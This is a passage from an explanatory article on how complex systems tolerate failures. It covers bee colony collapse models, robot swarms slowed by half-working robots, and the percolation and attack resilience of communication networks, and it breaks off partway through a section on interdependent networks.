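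If the high death rate persists, the colony collapses because bees start foraging early. If foragers died at a rate of 0.40 but bees still started foraging at 18.4 days old, as in the healthy colony, adults would live 20.9 days on average and the colony would stabilise at about 14,800 bees. Khoury and colleagues likewise conclude that a high forager death rate would not destroy a colony without the social response to it.

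Real bees would not necessarily do better to stay at home. Only about 1,800 of those 14,800 bees would be foragers, fewer than a third of the healthy colony's number. The equations include all the harm of sending young bees out but leave out the main benefit, which is food.

### Tracking bees that start early

In the basic model, every forager faces the same risk of death regardless of age. Perry, Søvik and colleagues tested this assumption in *Rapid behavioral maturation accelerates failure of stressed honey bee colonies* (2015). They altered the mix of ages in experimental colonies so that some bees would start foraging early. They fitted bees with radio tags and, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Stressed bees die sooner, leading to abrupt collapse of colonies* (2015), followed thousands of them throughout their lives.

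*Relationship between brain plasticity, learning and foraging performance in honey bees* describes a related experiment in which researchers removed a hive's foragers by moving the hive. They glued tags to about 1,500 newly emerged bees and added them to the hive the day after the move. The old foragers flew back to the previous location and got lost, so some of the young bees began foraging early to replace them. An antenna at the hive entrance recorded each bee going out and coming back.

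Perry and colleagues found that early foragers completed far fewer trips in their lives than bees that started at the normal age, and were more likely to die on their first flights. The colony therefore loses part of an early forager's time as a nurse and also gets a shorter foraging career from her. However, the researchers changed the colony's mix of ages but, judging by their summary, did not choose which bees went out early. Bees that start early may be weaker to begin with, in which case starting early would explain only part of their higher risk of death.

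Early foraging can still help a colony that needs food now. *Accelerated abdominal lipid depletion from pesticide treatment alters honey bee pollen foraging* notes that extra foragers immediately increase the colony's food intake, even though they die sooner and show lapses in spatial memory. In Queen Mary University of London's *'Stressed' young bees could be the cause of colony collapse*, Perry said that leaving the hive early was probably an adaptive response to a shortage of older foragers.

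Because young foragers die at a higher rate, a colony's response to losing foragers can turn a survivable stress into a fatal one. Forager deaths weaken social inhibition, so younger bees start foraging. They die faster than the bees they replace, which weakens inhibition further. For example, suppose an outside stress raises the forager death rate to 0.30. In the basic model, the colony survives with about 3,300 bees, which now start foraging at 11.8 days old instead of 18.4. If these younger foragers die a fifth faster than older ones would (an illustrative figure), the death rate rises to 0.36, which is above the critical rate, and the colony dies.

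When Perry and colleagues built this loop into a model and kept forager deaths high for a long time, the colony's final decline became much faster and left brood, food and a few adults in the hive. This resembles colony collapse disorder, the name researchers gave to a wave of unexplained losses from 2006 onwards in which beekeepers found hives with food and brood but almost no adult bees.

### What the model leaves out

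Khoury and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple, leaving out food stores, a separate count of brood, disease, seasons and any reserve of idle bees.

Khoury, Barron and Myerscough (2013), in *Modelling Food and Population Dynamics in Honey Bee Colonies*, added food and brood to the model. Food stores affect both how many larvae the colony raises and how soon hive bees start foraging, so a food shortage can make young bees start foraging even when older foragers are still alive. The model still has a critical death rate, but it now also depends on how much food each forager brings home and how much the bees and brood eat. Because well-stocked colonies can withstand more forager deaths, Perry's team suggested feeding struggling colonies, according to Macquarie University's *Ecology bee behaviour sees colonies collapse* (2015).

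Disease and parasites harm a colony partly by killing bees before they forage. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the critical forager death rate when a share $n$ of young bees dies, which amounts to replacing $L$ with $L(1-n)$. If a tenth of young bees die, the critical rate falls from 0.355 to about 0.304. If a fifth die, it falls to about 0.257, so the colony from the first worked case, with a forager death rate of 0.24, would be close to failure. The mite *Varroa destructor* harms both brood and foragers, so one infestation can both raise the forager death rate and lower the critical rate.

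Some young bees die outside the hive without ever foraging. *Stress drives premature hive exiting behavior that leads to death* (2024) describes an experiment in which stressed bees left the hive before they were physically able to fly and died near the entrance soon afterwards. Bees that leave this early contribute neither nursing nor food. The researchers propose adding this behaviour to models of colony collapse.

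The original model also includes nothing that makes small colonies especially fragile. Real colonies that become too small cannot keep their brood warm, and stressed colonies may eat their larvae. In the model, the decline slows towards the end. At a death rate of 0.40, a colony of 8,500 bees loses half of them in about five weeks but still has around 1,000 after five months.

Booton, Iwasa and colleagues (2017), in *Stress-Mediated Allee Effects Can Cause the Sudden Collapse of Honey Bee Colonies*, therefore added an Allee effect, meaning that each bee's risk of death rises as the colony gets smaller. The added risk per bee is $\mu/(\varphi + H + F)$, where $\mu$ is the level of stress and $\varphi$ limits the risk in very small colonies. As stress increases, the colony shrinks gradually until stress reaches a critical level. The colony is still sizeable at that point, but it no longer has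 a stable population size and collapses completely.

In the 2011 model, any surviving colony recovers once forager deaths fall below the critical rate, however few bees it has left. In Booton and colleagues' model, a colony that has fallen below a certain size dies even at a stress level that a larger colony could survive, much as an overloaded computer service can stay overloaded after the surge that caused it has passed. A higher laying rate or slower recruitment of foragers could offset high stress in their model, but stronger social inhibition could not save the colony.

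Seasons are harder to fit into a theory of steady states because a colony's size and the queen's laying rate change through the year. *Dynamic modelling of honey bee (Apis mellifera) colony growth and failure* accounts for these changes by simulating colonies day by day over three years. *BEEHAVE* (Becher, Grimm and colleagues, 2014) combines the life of the colony with foraging and mites. In such models, the timing and duration of a high death rate can matter as much as its level.

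### Does the threshold exist in real hives?

Bees start foraging earlier when foragers disappear, and early foragers die sooner. The evidence for these individual steps is fairly good, but it is much weaker for a threshold at or near 0.355.

Khoury and colleagues compared their model with data from four real colonies. The model predicted that bees would begin foraging at an average age of 17.6 to 20.4 days, and the observed averages were 18.4 to 23.8 days. It also slightly overestimated how long the bees lived. Forager death rates in these colonies ranged from 0.114 to 0.154, less than half the critical rate, so the comparison supports the model for healthy colonies but does not test the critical rate itself.

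Ordinary stresses may also fall well short of the model's threshold. Bee Culture's *Found in Translation* describes a field study in which a stressor cut the median foraging career from ten days to eight. If foragers die at a constant rate, the threshold corresponds to a median of about two days. A stress that only reduces the median to eight days would destroy a colony only in combination with other causes, such as deaths of young bees. Not every stress makes bees start foraging early, either. In the 2023 study of lipid depletion, the pesticide treatment changed what bees foraged for but not when they began.

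Real colonies also seem to collapse faster than simulated ones. The amount of abandoned brood in collapsed hives suggests that most adults vanish within a few weeks, whereas the populations simulated by Khoury and colleagues took about 200 days to fall close to zero. Perry and colleagues showed that adding faster deaths among young foragers narrows this gap, but adding an Allee effect does too, so a rapid collapse alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, a review from December 2025, describes the mechanisms behind colony failure as largely hypothetical and in need of experiments.

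Proverbio and colleagues looked for signs of an approaching threshold in 2018 records from ten hives in northern Italy. Researchers had treated five of the colonies against *Varroa* mites and left the other five untreated. Four of the untreated colonies died, and all the treated ones survived. This shows how deadly the mites can be, but nobody measured forager death rates, so the data cannot show whether the four colonies crossed a critical value.

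The team tested the common idea that a system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If it does, its measurements should vary more, and each should resemble the previous one more closely. In simulated colonies, these signs became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and a single year gave no lasting signal. In the real hives, the team scored several features of the temperature record on how well they separated colonies that failed from those that survived, where 0.5 is equal to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With readings every 20 minutes, variability scored 0.53 and the resemblance between successive readings scored 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66, but ten colonies are too few for that figure to be reliable, and the healthy hives also cooled in autumn.

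## Robot swarms with failed members

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that work together without a leader, each reacting only to what it senses nearby. Researchers often claim that swarms are robust by default because no single robot is essential. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) pointed out that few had tested this claim and that "robust" had several meanings. Some researchers meant that simple robots seldom break, others that a swarm copes with difficult surroundings, and most that it tolerates the loss of members. Winfield and Nembrini examined the possible faults one by one and found that most had little effect on the swarm. The main exception was motor failure in a robot whose other electronics keep working.

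### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured this effect on ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots that had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each e-puck has a ring of eight infrared sensors, and it also flashes infrared light 80 times a second so that the others can distinguish it from the background. All ten robots run the same program:

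1. If another robot or an obstacle is too close, turn away from it.
2. If 2.5 seconds pass without such a manoeuvre, turn towards the centre of the swarm, estimated from which sensors detect flashing.
3. While the beacon's light is visible, start turning away from other robots at a slightly greater distance.

The first two rules keep the robots together at a roughly constant spacing, and the third makes the group move. A robot's beacon sensor detects only whether light arrives, not its direction. Robots at the front block the light for those behind, and the front robots keep a little more distance from their neighbours than the shaded ones do. This difference makes the group drift towards the beacon, at 12.4 cm a minute for ten robots.

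A single robot cannot do this task alone, because the direction of the beacon shows up only in the pattern of lit and shaded robots. In the experiments, the drift appeared only with five or more robots.

The swarm is therefore a k-out-of-N system with $k = 5$. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot works for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. If failures are independent, the probability that at least five of the ten robots are still working is 99.5% after 100 minutes. It falls to 92% after 200 minutes, by which time the swarm has travelled about 25 metres, and to 71% after 300 minutes. The true probabilities may be lower, since the researchers suspected that the e-puck's battery connector makes it fail more often. The calculation also assumes that a failed robot has no effect on the others.

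### How a half-working robot holds back the swarm

To test that assumption, Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail during the journey and timed how long the others took to get clear of them. They call this the self-repair time, although the swarm leaves the failed robots behind without repairing them. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
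|---|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot fails completely | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot's motors fail | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots' motors fail | 1,279 s | swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A completely dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is less than the normal variation between runs. A robot that lost only its motors delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two robots without working motors, the swarm failed in four of ten runs, so the mean of 1,279 seconds understates the harm. In the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots still stayed behind with the failed ones.

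A dead robot emits no light, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. A robot with failed motors keeps flashing, and its neighbours still include it in their estimates of the swarm's centre. As the group moves on, the robots at the back detect flashing behind them and turn back towards it. The swarm breaks free only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull. In one run, a robot's motors failed after about 450 seconds, and all but one of the healthy robots took another 700 seconds to escape. The remaining healthy robot kept circling the failed one.

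A low battery can cause this kind of failure. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let the batteries of four e-pucks run down. The wheels stopped first, and the robots went on signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. Such a robot can therefore anchor the swarm for about twice as long as the ten robots needed, on average, to escape from one anchor. Robots that leave the charger together are also likely to run down at about the same time, so these failures would not be independent.

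### Why a larger swarm is less reliable

Adding robots seems an obvious remedy, but Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that it makes this swarm worse. Its speed $v$ falls as the number of robots $N$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Its diameter $d$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, because the robots keep the same spacing and cover a larger area. With constants $C$ and $D$,

$$v = \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad d = D\sqrt{N}$$

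A robot can fail anywhere between the front and the back, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to get clear. The time this takes is

$$t_s = \frac{d}{2v} = \frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape from one robot with failed motors, so $D/2C$ is 87.9 seconds and $t_s = 87.9N$. If the swarm doubles in size, it takes twice as long to escape, and twice as many robots can fail in each minute of that time. The expected number of new failures therefore grows roughly with $N^2$, but the number of failures the swarm can survive grows only with $N$.

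The researchers estimated the second number from the same experiments. The swarm always escaped from one robot with failed motors but often not from two, so they assumed that at least 90% of the robots must work ($k = 0.9N$). The five robots that produce the drift are enough only if the failed ones do not interfere.

Consider 40 robots with an average working time of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, between failures. They need $87.9 \times 40 = 3{,}516$ seconds, or 59 minutes, to get clear. Each robot fails during that time with probability

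$$1 - e^{-3516/28800} \approx 0.115$$

On average 4.6 robots fail, and the swarm can survive four failures. The probability of four or fewer is 51%. The same calculation for other sizes gives this:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures it can survive | Average failures in that time | Reliability, 8-hour MTBF | Reliability, 24-hour MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 97% | 99.6% |
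| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 89% | 99% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 51% | 98% |
| 60 | 88 min | 6 | 10 | 11% | 94% |
| 100 | 147 min | 10 | 26 | under 0.01% | 63% |

If robots last 8 hours between failures, the average number of failures exceeds the number the swarm can survive once the swarm has more than about 35 robots. This limit rises in proportion to the time between failures, reaching a little over 100 robots at 24 hours. Bjerknes and Winfield find that the same change raises the size of the largest swarm with 90% reliability from 20 robots to 70. They call the change from 8 to 24 hours a four-fold increase, but it is three-fold.

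If the robots failed completely instead of losing only their motors, the swarm would be much more likely to survive. Based on the 387 seconds measured for one dead robot, a swarm of 40 would get clear of it in 26 minutes and survive with a probability of 94%, even if it still needed 90% of its robots working. It probably needs fewer, since a swarm of ten always coped with two dead robots.

These percentages are rough because they extrapolate from ten robots to a hundred, and the formula for $t_s$ does not account for several anchors at once, although two held the real swarm back for longer than one. A large swarm might also pull free of a single anchor more easily than a small one. A robot with a low battery stops signalling after about 28 minutes, so for this kind of failure the formula is probably too pessimistic above roughly 20 robots. On the other hand, each reliability figure covers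 only the time needed to get clear once, and a long journey would include many such periods.

### Team tasks and tasks for one robot

Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which needs several robots interacting, from parallel work, which any one robot could finish alone but more slowly. They argue that the k-out-of-N model applies to any team task. Their calculation of repair time applies only to this algorithm, but they expect a similar limit in any swarm where robots can fail faster than the swarm recovers. They also suggest that large self-organising systems, including insect swarms and the cells of a body, cannot function without some active defence against failed or rogue members. An experiment with ten robots is far too little evidence for that, but it provides the one counterexample needed to refute the claim that every swarm is robust by default.

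O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated robots that collect items from three sites in an arena ten metres square and bring them to a base. In one version, each robot could determine its own position, so it could work alone. In the other, robots could locate themselves only through a chain of neighbours reaching back to the base, and a robot cut off from this chain had to stop. O'Keeffe tested both versions in an open arena and in one divided into three corridors.

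Ten robots working independently in the open collected a median of 10 items each in 15 minutes. When six of them had motor faults, the four healthy ones collected a median of 11. Ten robots that depended on a chain in the corridors collected 4 items each when all worked. When two had motor faults, the healthy robots collected a median of zero.

When 20 robots worked in the same corridors, they collected 5 items each without faults, and the healthy ones still collected 5 each when eight robots had motor faults. The larger swarm was more robust here, probably because it had spare robots to keep the chain unbroken. Whether extra robots help therefore depends on what the failed ones do. Extra robots can replace a missing link, but in the beacon swarm they also increase the time that a failed robot acting as an anchor holds the others back.

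### Detecting failed robots and removing them

In all these experiments, the robots had no means of recognising that a neighbour had failed. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a method based on fireflies that flash in time with each other. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its rhythm to match its neighbours. If a robot stops flashing, the others treat it as failed. According to Bjerknes and Winfield, working robots can then grab and remove the failed one. Christensen and colleagues tested detection on real robots and in simulation and found it correct and timely. A group with simulated repair abilities survived fairly high failure rates.

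Missing flashes reveal a dead robot, but an e-puck with failed motors goes on flashing. In his dissertation, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Christensen has the robot detect its own fault. He recorded sensor data from real robots before and after introducing faults, and trained neural networks to recognise the difference. A robot that detects a fault in itself can then stop flashing, so that its partial failure looks like a crash to the rest of the group. In the beacon swarm, a faulty robot that switches off its infrared light should likewise become an ordinary obstacle instead of an anchor, as long as it can still detect the fault and act on it.

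Neighbours can also judge a robot by its behaviour. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) argues that swarms need to detect faults actively to become as robust as their design allows. Its method summarises each robot's behaviour as a set of features, so it can be used for many kinds of fault.

Timmis and colleagues proposed repairing the anchored robot where it stands. They modelled their method on the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that encloses an infection. Healthy robots gather around a robot that has too little power to move and share energy with it. In simulations of ten e-pucks, this let the swarm resume its journey. The method works for low batteries but not broken motors, and it uses energy that the healthy robots may soon need.

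O'Keeffe tried to prevent failures instead. Many motors and sensors deteriorate gradually, for example as dirt builds up, so a robot can drive back to base for maintenance while it still works. He compared this with shutting down a faulty robot wherever it is and sending a replacement. In his simulation, every motor and sensor wore out at its own random rate, typically within about 20 minutes.

The robots identified faults by comparing recent records of their speed, turning, power use and sensing range. If one robot kept showing a pattern that the others did not, the software flagged it as faulty. On average, the software caught motor faults when the motor was at 63% of full condition, close to the best moment for sending a robot home. However, if one cause, such as dust, wore down most of the robots in the same way, the shared pattern would look normal.

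In ten of the eleven comparisons with this detector, swarms collected more items when they sent robots home than when they shut them down. The gain was between 64% and 209% in nine of those, and 950% in the tenth because the swarm that shut robots down had collected so little. The exception was a chain of five robots in the open, where sending robots home reduced the number of items collected by 60%. Five robots were too few to maintain the chain, and replacements did better when the stranded robots stayed in place to extend it.

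Most of the gain came from timing, because the detector flagged faults too early for shutdown to work well. O'Keeffe therefore also compared returning robots with robots that shut down at the best possible moment. Leaving out the five-robot exception, returning ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, and the difference was at most 6% in six of the ten comparisons. Returning was clearly better mainly in crowded corridors, where abandoned robots block the way. Even in the open, robots slowed down to get around abandoned ones, which made them more likely to fail in the same place and enlarge the obstacle. Returning also saves the robot for later use, a benefit that the count of items doesn't include.

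### Temporary leaders and backup paths

A leader makes a swarm easier to direct but is normally a single point of failure. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy in which any robot can take over any position, including the top one. Each robot starts as the leader of a group of one. When two groups meet, one can join the other, and the joining group's leader gives up that role. Robots pass sensor readings up the hierarchy and instructions down it, communicating only with their direct neighbours. If the leader fails, the nearest robot takes its place and continues with the same goals.

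The researchers tested this on real e-pucks and quadrotor drones in a laboratory, disabling robots during a mission without replacing them. When ground robots failed, the others stayed connected and finished. Losing a drone was worse, because it cut off some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy. In one of the five trials, a drone failed after about 85 seconds, and the only remaining drone gathered the ground robots it could reach and completed the mission. In simulations with 65 robots, each robot failed with a probability of one third or two thirds. The survivors that were not physically trapped reorganised themselves in all 100 trials, even when the leader failed.

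These loss rates are impressive, but the failed robots shut down completely, and the beacon swarm handled that kind of failure well too. The hierarchy also has a size limit. In simulations without failures, groups of up to 125 robots always formed within the time allowed, but groups of 220 to 250 robots failed to do so in about a fifth of trials.

A robot that sends wrong information only some of the time is harder to deal with, since it may look healthy when another robot checks it. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, built on the hierarchy to handle such robots. Most robots in their formation take their position from two others, called parents, that are closer to the leader. Before anything goes wrong, each robot also sets up backup paths to the leader through other neighbours. It then compares the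 position data from its parents with that from the backups. If at least half of the backup paths indicate a fault, the robot switches to one of them and returns to the original path once the data have settled. A minimum waiting time keeps it from switching back and forth.

In simulations of 20 robots, the method worked best when faults were frequent. When both parents were faulty, it detected about 34% of faults if they occurred 1% of the time, and more than 90% if they occurred at least 30% of the time. False alarms, in which healthy data trigger an unnecessary switch, were more common when faults were rare. With very little communication noise, they fell from about 21% when faults were rarest to under 10% once faults occurred 15% of the time.

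The team also simulated 200 robots in which faults occurred at random with a 10% probability each second. Without protection, the entire formation broke up within 25 seconds. With backup paths, nearly all the robots held their positions until the researchers raised the fault probability to 35% for 20 seconds. About half the robots were lost by the end of that burst, and they did not recover because each missed fault added a lasting error to a robot's position. More than 30 robots were still in formation at the end of the 100-second trial.

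The method assumes that the leader and at least one path to it are free of faults. Zhu and colleagues showed that a swarm can replace a leader that stops working, but a leader that keeps working and sends out wrong positions would mislead every robot below it. A fault shared by all the robots near the leader would have the same effect, since every backup path runs through them.

### Failure rates outside the laboratory

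Zhu and colleagues flew their drones in a small indoor arena. Oğuz and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, as did O'Keeffe. Their results show how a group can reorganise itself, but they do not give a loss rate for drone groups on real missions, where weather, interference or an attack could disable many drones at once.

Crestani and Godary-Dejean report in *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* that single ground robots on army missions had 1.16 failures a day, 95% of which ended the mission. On missions at the World Trade Center, observers counted 1.4 minor failures a minute. Much of the difference comes from what the observers recorded as a failure, so an average such as the eight hours in the beacon calculation means little without a definition of failure. A useful record for a swarm would also include whether each failed robot went silent or kept signalling,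 because the ten e-pucks took more than twice as long to get away from robots that kept signalling.

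## Communication networks that lose nodes

Most communication networks have fixed links, so a node that loses a neighbour cannot move towards another one as a robot can. When a node such as a telephone exchange or an Internet router fails, it can cut off other nodes that still work. The damage therefore depends on the layout of the links as well as the number of nodes that fail.

### Baran's simulated attacks

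In the early 1960s, the engineer Paul Baran studied how several hundred US military communication stations could stay in contact after a nuclear attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three network layouts. In a centralised network, every station links only to a central station, so losing that station disconnects all the others. A decentralised network joins several such stars together, so the loss of a few centres can break it. In a distributed network, each station links to several neighbours, forming a mesh like a fishing net.

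Baran measured survival as the share of all stations that survive an attack and can still reach the largest connected group of survivors. If 70 of 100 stations survive, but 10 of them can contact only each other, the network scores 60%. He chose this strict measure because the stations had to be able to work together after the attack.

His simulated network had 324 stations in an 18-by-18 square. He varied its redundancy level, which is roughly the number of links divided by the number of stations. Level 1 has just enough links to join all the stations. Level 2 is a square grid, in which each station away from the edge has four links. At level 4, each of these stations has eight.

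Baran then destroyed stations at random, each with the same probability. He treated this evenly spread attack as the worst case because concentrating on cutting the network in two would be less effective. If the cut had to sever 32 links and each weapon had a 50% chance of hitting, the attacker would need 288 weapons for a 90% chance of success, and the larger half would still contain almost 50% of the stations.

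If an attack destroys half the stations, no layout can score more than 50%. At level 3, with six links per station, the network stayed close to this limit even under very heavy attacks. Baran concluded that links beyond level 3 or 4 added little. He also found that each network withstood increasing damage up to a point and then deteriorated rapidly. Links could be much less reliable than stations, since with all stations intact, the network lost little even when its links were down half the time.

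These results assume that messages can take any path that still exists. Baran compared this with a common method of the time, which gave each pair of stations a few fixed paths. Suppose two stations have three separate paths, each through ten other stations, and an attack destroys 20% of stations. A given path survives with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the chance that at least one of the three survives is only 29%. In Baran's simulation, too, networks limited to fixed paths lost far more connections than networks that could use any surviving path.

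He proposed "hot-potato" routing to find the surviving paths without a central controller. Each message carries a counter that goes up by one each time a station forwards it. If a message from station E arrives over link 1 with a count of seven, link 1 probably leads back to E in seven steps. Each station keeps a table of these counts and sends messages for E over the link with the lowest count. If that link is busy or broken, the station immediately uses the next best. Recent counts change the table more than old ones, so the routes adapt to damage. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with empty tables, traffic soon flowed efficiently at loads of up to about half the links' capacity.

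Baran noted in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) that redundancy provides its full benefit only if disturbances affect each element independently, as they did in his simulations.

The builders of the ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, mainly wanted to share expensive computers, according to CircleID's *The Fragile Network*, though many people believe the network was a product of war planning. But the Internet does automatically send traffic around damage.

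### When a network falls apart

The sudden deterioration that Baran saw is an example of percolation, the physics of how far connections extend through a structure with missing pieces. As a large network loses nodes at random, single nodes and small groups are cut off first, while most survivors remain in one large connected part. Once a critical fraction $f$ of the nodes is gone, the large part breaks into fragments, each a negligible share of the whole.

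Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), derived this fraction for networks whose nodes link to each other at random. If $k$ is the number of links at a node, then

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}, \qquad K = \frac{\text{mean of } k^2}{\text{mean of } k}$$

$K$ is the average number of links at a node reached by following a link. It is usually higher than the average over all nodes because a node with ten links is at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one. One of the $K$ links leads back to the previous node, so $K-1$ lead onward. After a random loss of a fraction $f$ of nodes, an average of $(K-1)(1-f)$ onward links still reach a working node. Paths keep branching through much of the network if this number is above 1, and soon die out if it is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives the critical fraction, $f = 1 - 1/(K-1)$.

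Take a random network with four links per node on average, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link. The number of links per node then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The mean of $k^2$ is therefore $4^2 + 4 = 20$, which gives $K = 5$ and

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{4} = 0.75$$

A random network breaks up when the fraction of its nodes lost reaches one minus one over the average number of links per node, as *Network resilience* (2020) notes. A network with an average of four links per node therefore breaks up when 75% of its nodes are gone. With half the nodes gone, about 80% of the survivors are still in the largest connected part, but with 70% gone, only 31% are.

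The formula leaves out loops, so it does not fit Baran's mesh. Many links in a mesh lead to stations that a message could already reach by another short route, so a mesh breaks up sooner than a random network with as many links.

A few hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, raise the critical fraction. Suppose 99 of every 100 nodes have 3 links and the hundredth has 103. The average is still four, but the mean of $k^2$ rises to 115, $K$ to 28.75 and the critical fraction to 96%. Random losses mostly remove ordinary nodes, and each surviving hub keeps many other nodes connected.

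Cohen and colleagues applied this to the Internet, which they took to be scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with $k$ links is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ (a power law), so very large hubs are rare but do occur. With $\alpha$ near 2.5 and a million nodes, $K$ is about 100, and the network breaks up only after losing about 99% of its nodes.

That figure is easy to overrate. If 90% of the nodes fail, everyone who depends on them is offline even if the remaining 10% form a connected network. The formula also doesn't show how much traffic that network could carry.

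### Attacks on the best-connected nodes

An attacker can choose which nodes to remove. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated a random network and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or in order, starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. The order of removal made a large difference in the scale-free network but little difference in the random network, where all nodes have similar numbers of links.

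They repeated the test on two real networks. One was a map of the Internet's autonomous systems, which are networks that each belong to one organisation, such as a telephone company or a university. The other was a sample of web pages and the links between them.

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best-connected nodes | Break-up when the best-connected go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scale-free network, 10,000 nodes | Path length unchanged with 5% removed | Path length doubles with 5% removed | 18% removed |
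| Internet, 6,209 autonomous systems | Path length unchanged with 2.5% removed | Path length more than triples with 2.5% removed | About 3% removed |
| World Wide Web, 325,729 pages | Path length constant after a slight rise | Path length increases | 6.7% removed |

On this map, an attacker could break up the Internet by removing about 190 well-chosen autonomous systems. Cohen, Erez and colleagues found in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that such attacks harm service even before the network breaks up.

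In the network with one hub per hundred nodes, the hubs hold about a quarter of all link ends. With the hubs in place, the network breaks up only after losing 96% of its nodes at random, but once the hubs are removed, losing a third of the remaining nodes at random is enough. Police trying to dismantle a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can exploit the same weakness.

### Does the Internet have central hubs?

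Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that the physical Internet has no such central hubs. They examined Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, whose operators published its exact layout. Its core was a sparse mesh of routers in 11 cities, joined by fast long-distance connections, and each router had only a few links. Routers with many links existed only at the edge, where they connected local users.

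Router capacity and the cost of cable both favor this layout. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so companies combine the traffic of many users near the edge of the network and send it over a few fast lines. A central hub with hundreds of fast links would need a router that nobody can build, and its cables would cost too much.

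Doyle and colleagues then compared two small artificial networks with exactly the same distribution of links per node. One had its best-connected routers in the centre, as the scale-free models assume, and the other had them at the edge, around an Abilene-style core. The Abilene-style network could carry about 576 gigabits per second, but the other could carry only 4.9 because its central routers became overloaded.

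The researchers removed up to 20 routers from each network, about a fifth of the total, each time choosing the router whose loss would do the most damage and rerouting traffic within the capacity of those that remained. The hub network was fragile, as Albert and colleagues predicted. The Abilene-style network tolerated the losses well, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the undamaged hub network. The networks had identical link counts, so link counts alone do not determine whether a network has a weak centre.

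This is a strong argument against hubs in the router network, although the comparison used simplified networks the researchers designed. It does not directly refute the test by Albert and colleagues, who removed autonomous systems, not routers. In *The Internet is not scale-free*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, sgorman1 (2005) made a similar objection, accepting that the scale-free model fails but noting that nobody had refuted the empirical work on removing hubs. Some later papers blur the distinction between routers and autonomous systems. For example, *Towards attack tolerant networks* cites Albert and colleagues as having shown that the router network is vulnerable.

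An autonomous system is also much harder to remove than a router. A large one may have routers in dozens of cities, so physical attacks would seldom destroy all of them, but a shared software or configuration fault might disable them all. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three maps of autonomous systems with artificially rewired versions and found that robustness at this level, too, depends on which nodes link to which as well as on how many links each node has.

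Doyle and colleagues instead see the Internet's main weakness as parts that "fail on", meaning that they stay connected and misuse the rules on which all the others rely. Worms, spam and hijacked equipment are examples. The Internet copes much better with parts that "fail off", because its routing rules allow for missing components. In the terms of the first section, parts that fail on are Byzantine failures and parts that fail off are crash failures.

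Researchers also dispute more broadly how common scale-free networks are. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested 927 data sets from biology, technology, society and other fields. Only 4% met their strictest definition of scale-free, and 52% met their weakest, which requires only that a power law fit no worse than the alternatives. The published version (2019) adds that a log-normal distribution, which also allows for hubs but makes the largest ones rarer, fits most of the networks at least as well as a power law.

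Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, objected that no real network follows a pure power law, much as no real object moves without friction. They required a power law only for the nodes with the most links and allowed small deviations even there. In their collection, 49% of the undirected networks, including the Internet, count as scale-free by this standard. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks clearer terminology could settle much of the argument.

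The label matters less than the dispute suggests for estimating how many failures a particular network can survive, because $K$ can be calculated directly from the network's actual link counts, whatever curve fits them best. The location of the hubs, in the centre or at the edge, is a more serious problem, because the formula assumes random connections and engineers do not connect routers at random.

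### Networks that depend on each other

A node can also stop working because it depends on another network that has failed. A telephone exchange needs electricity, and a power station needs communication lines to control it. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in final form in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out how such dependence affects the critical fraction.

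Their model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B and the other way round, and if either stops working, so does its partner. A node also stops if it loses contact with the largest part of its own network. A failure then spreads as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B stop.
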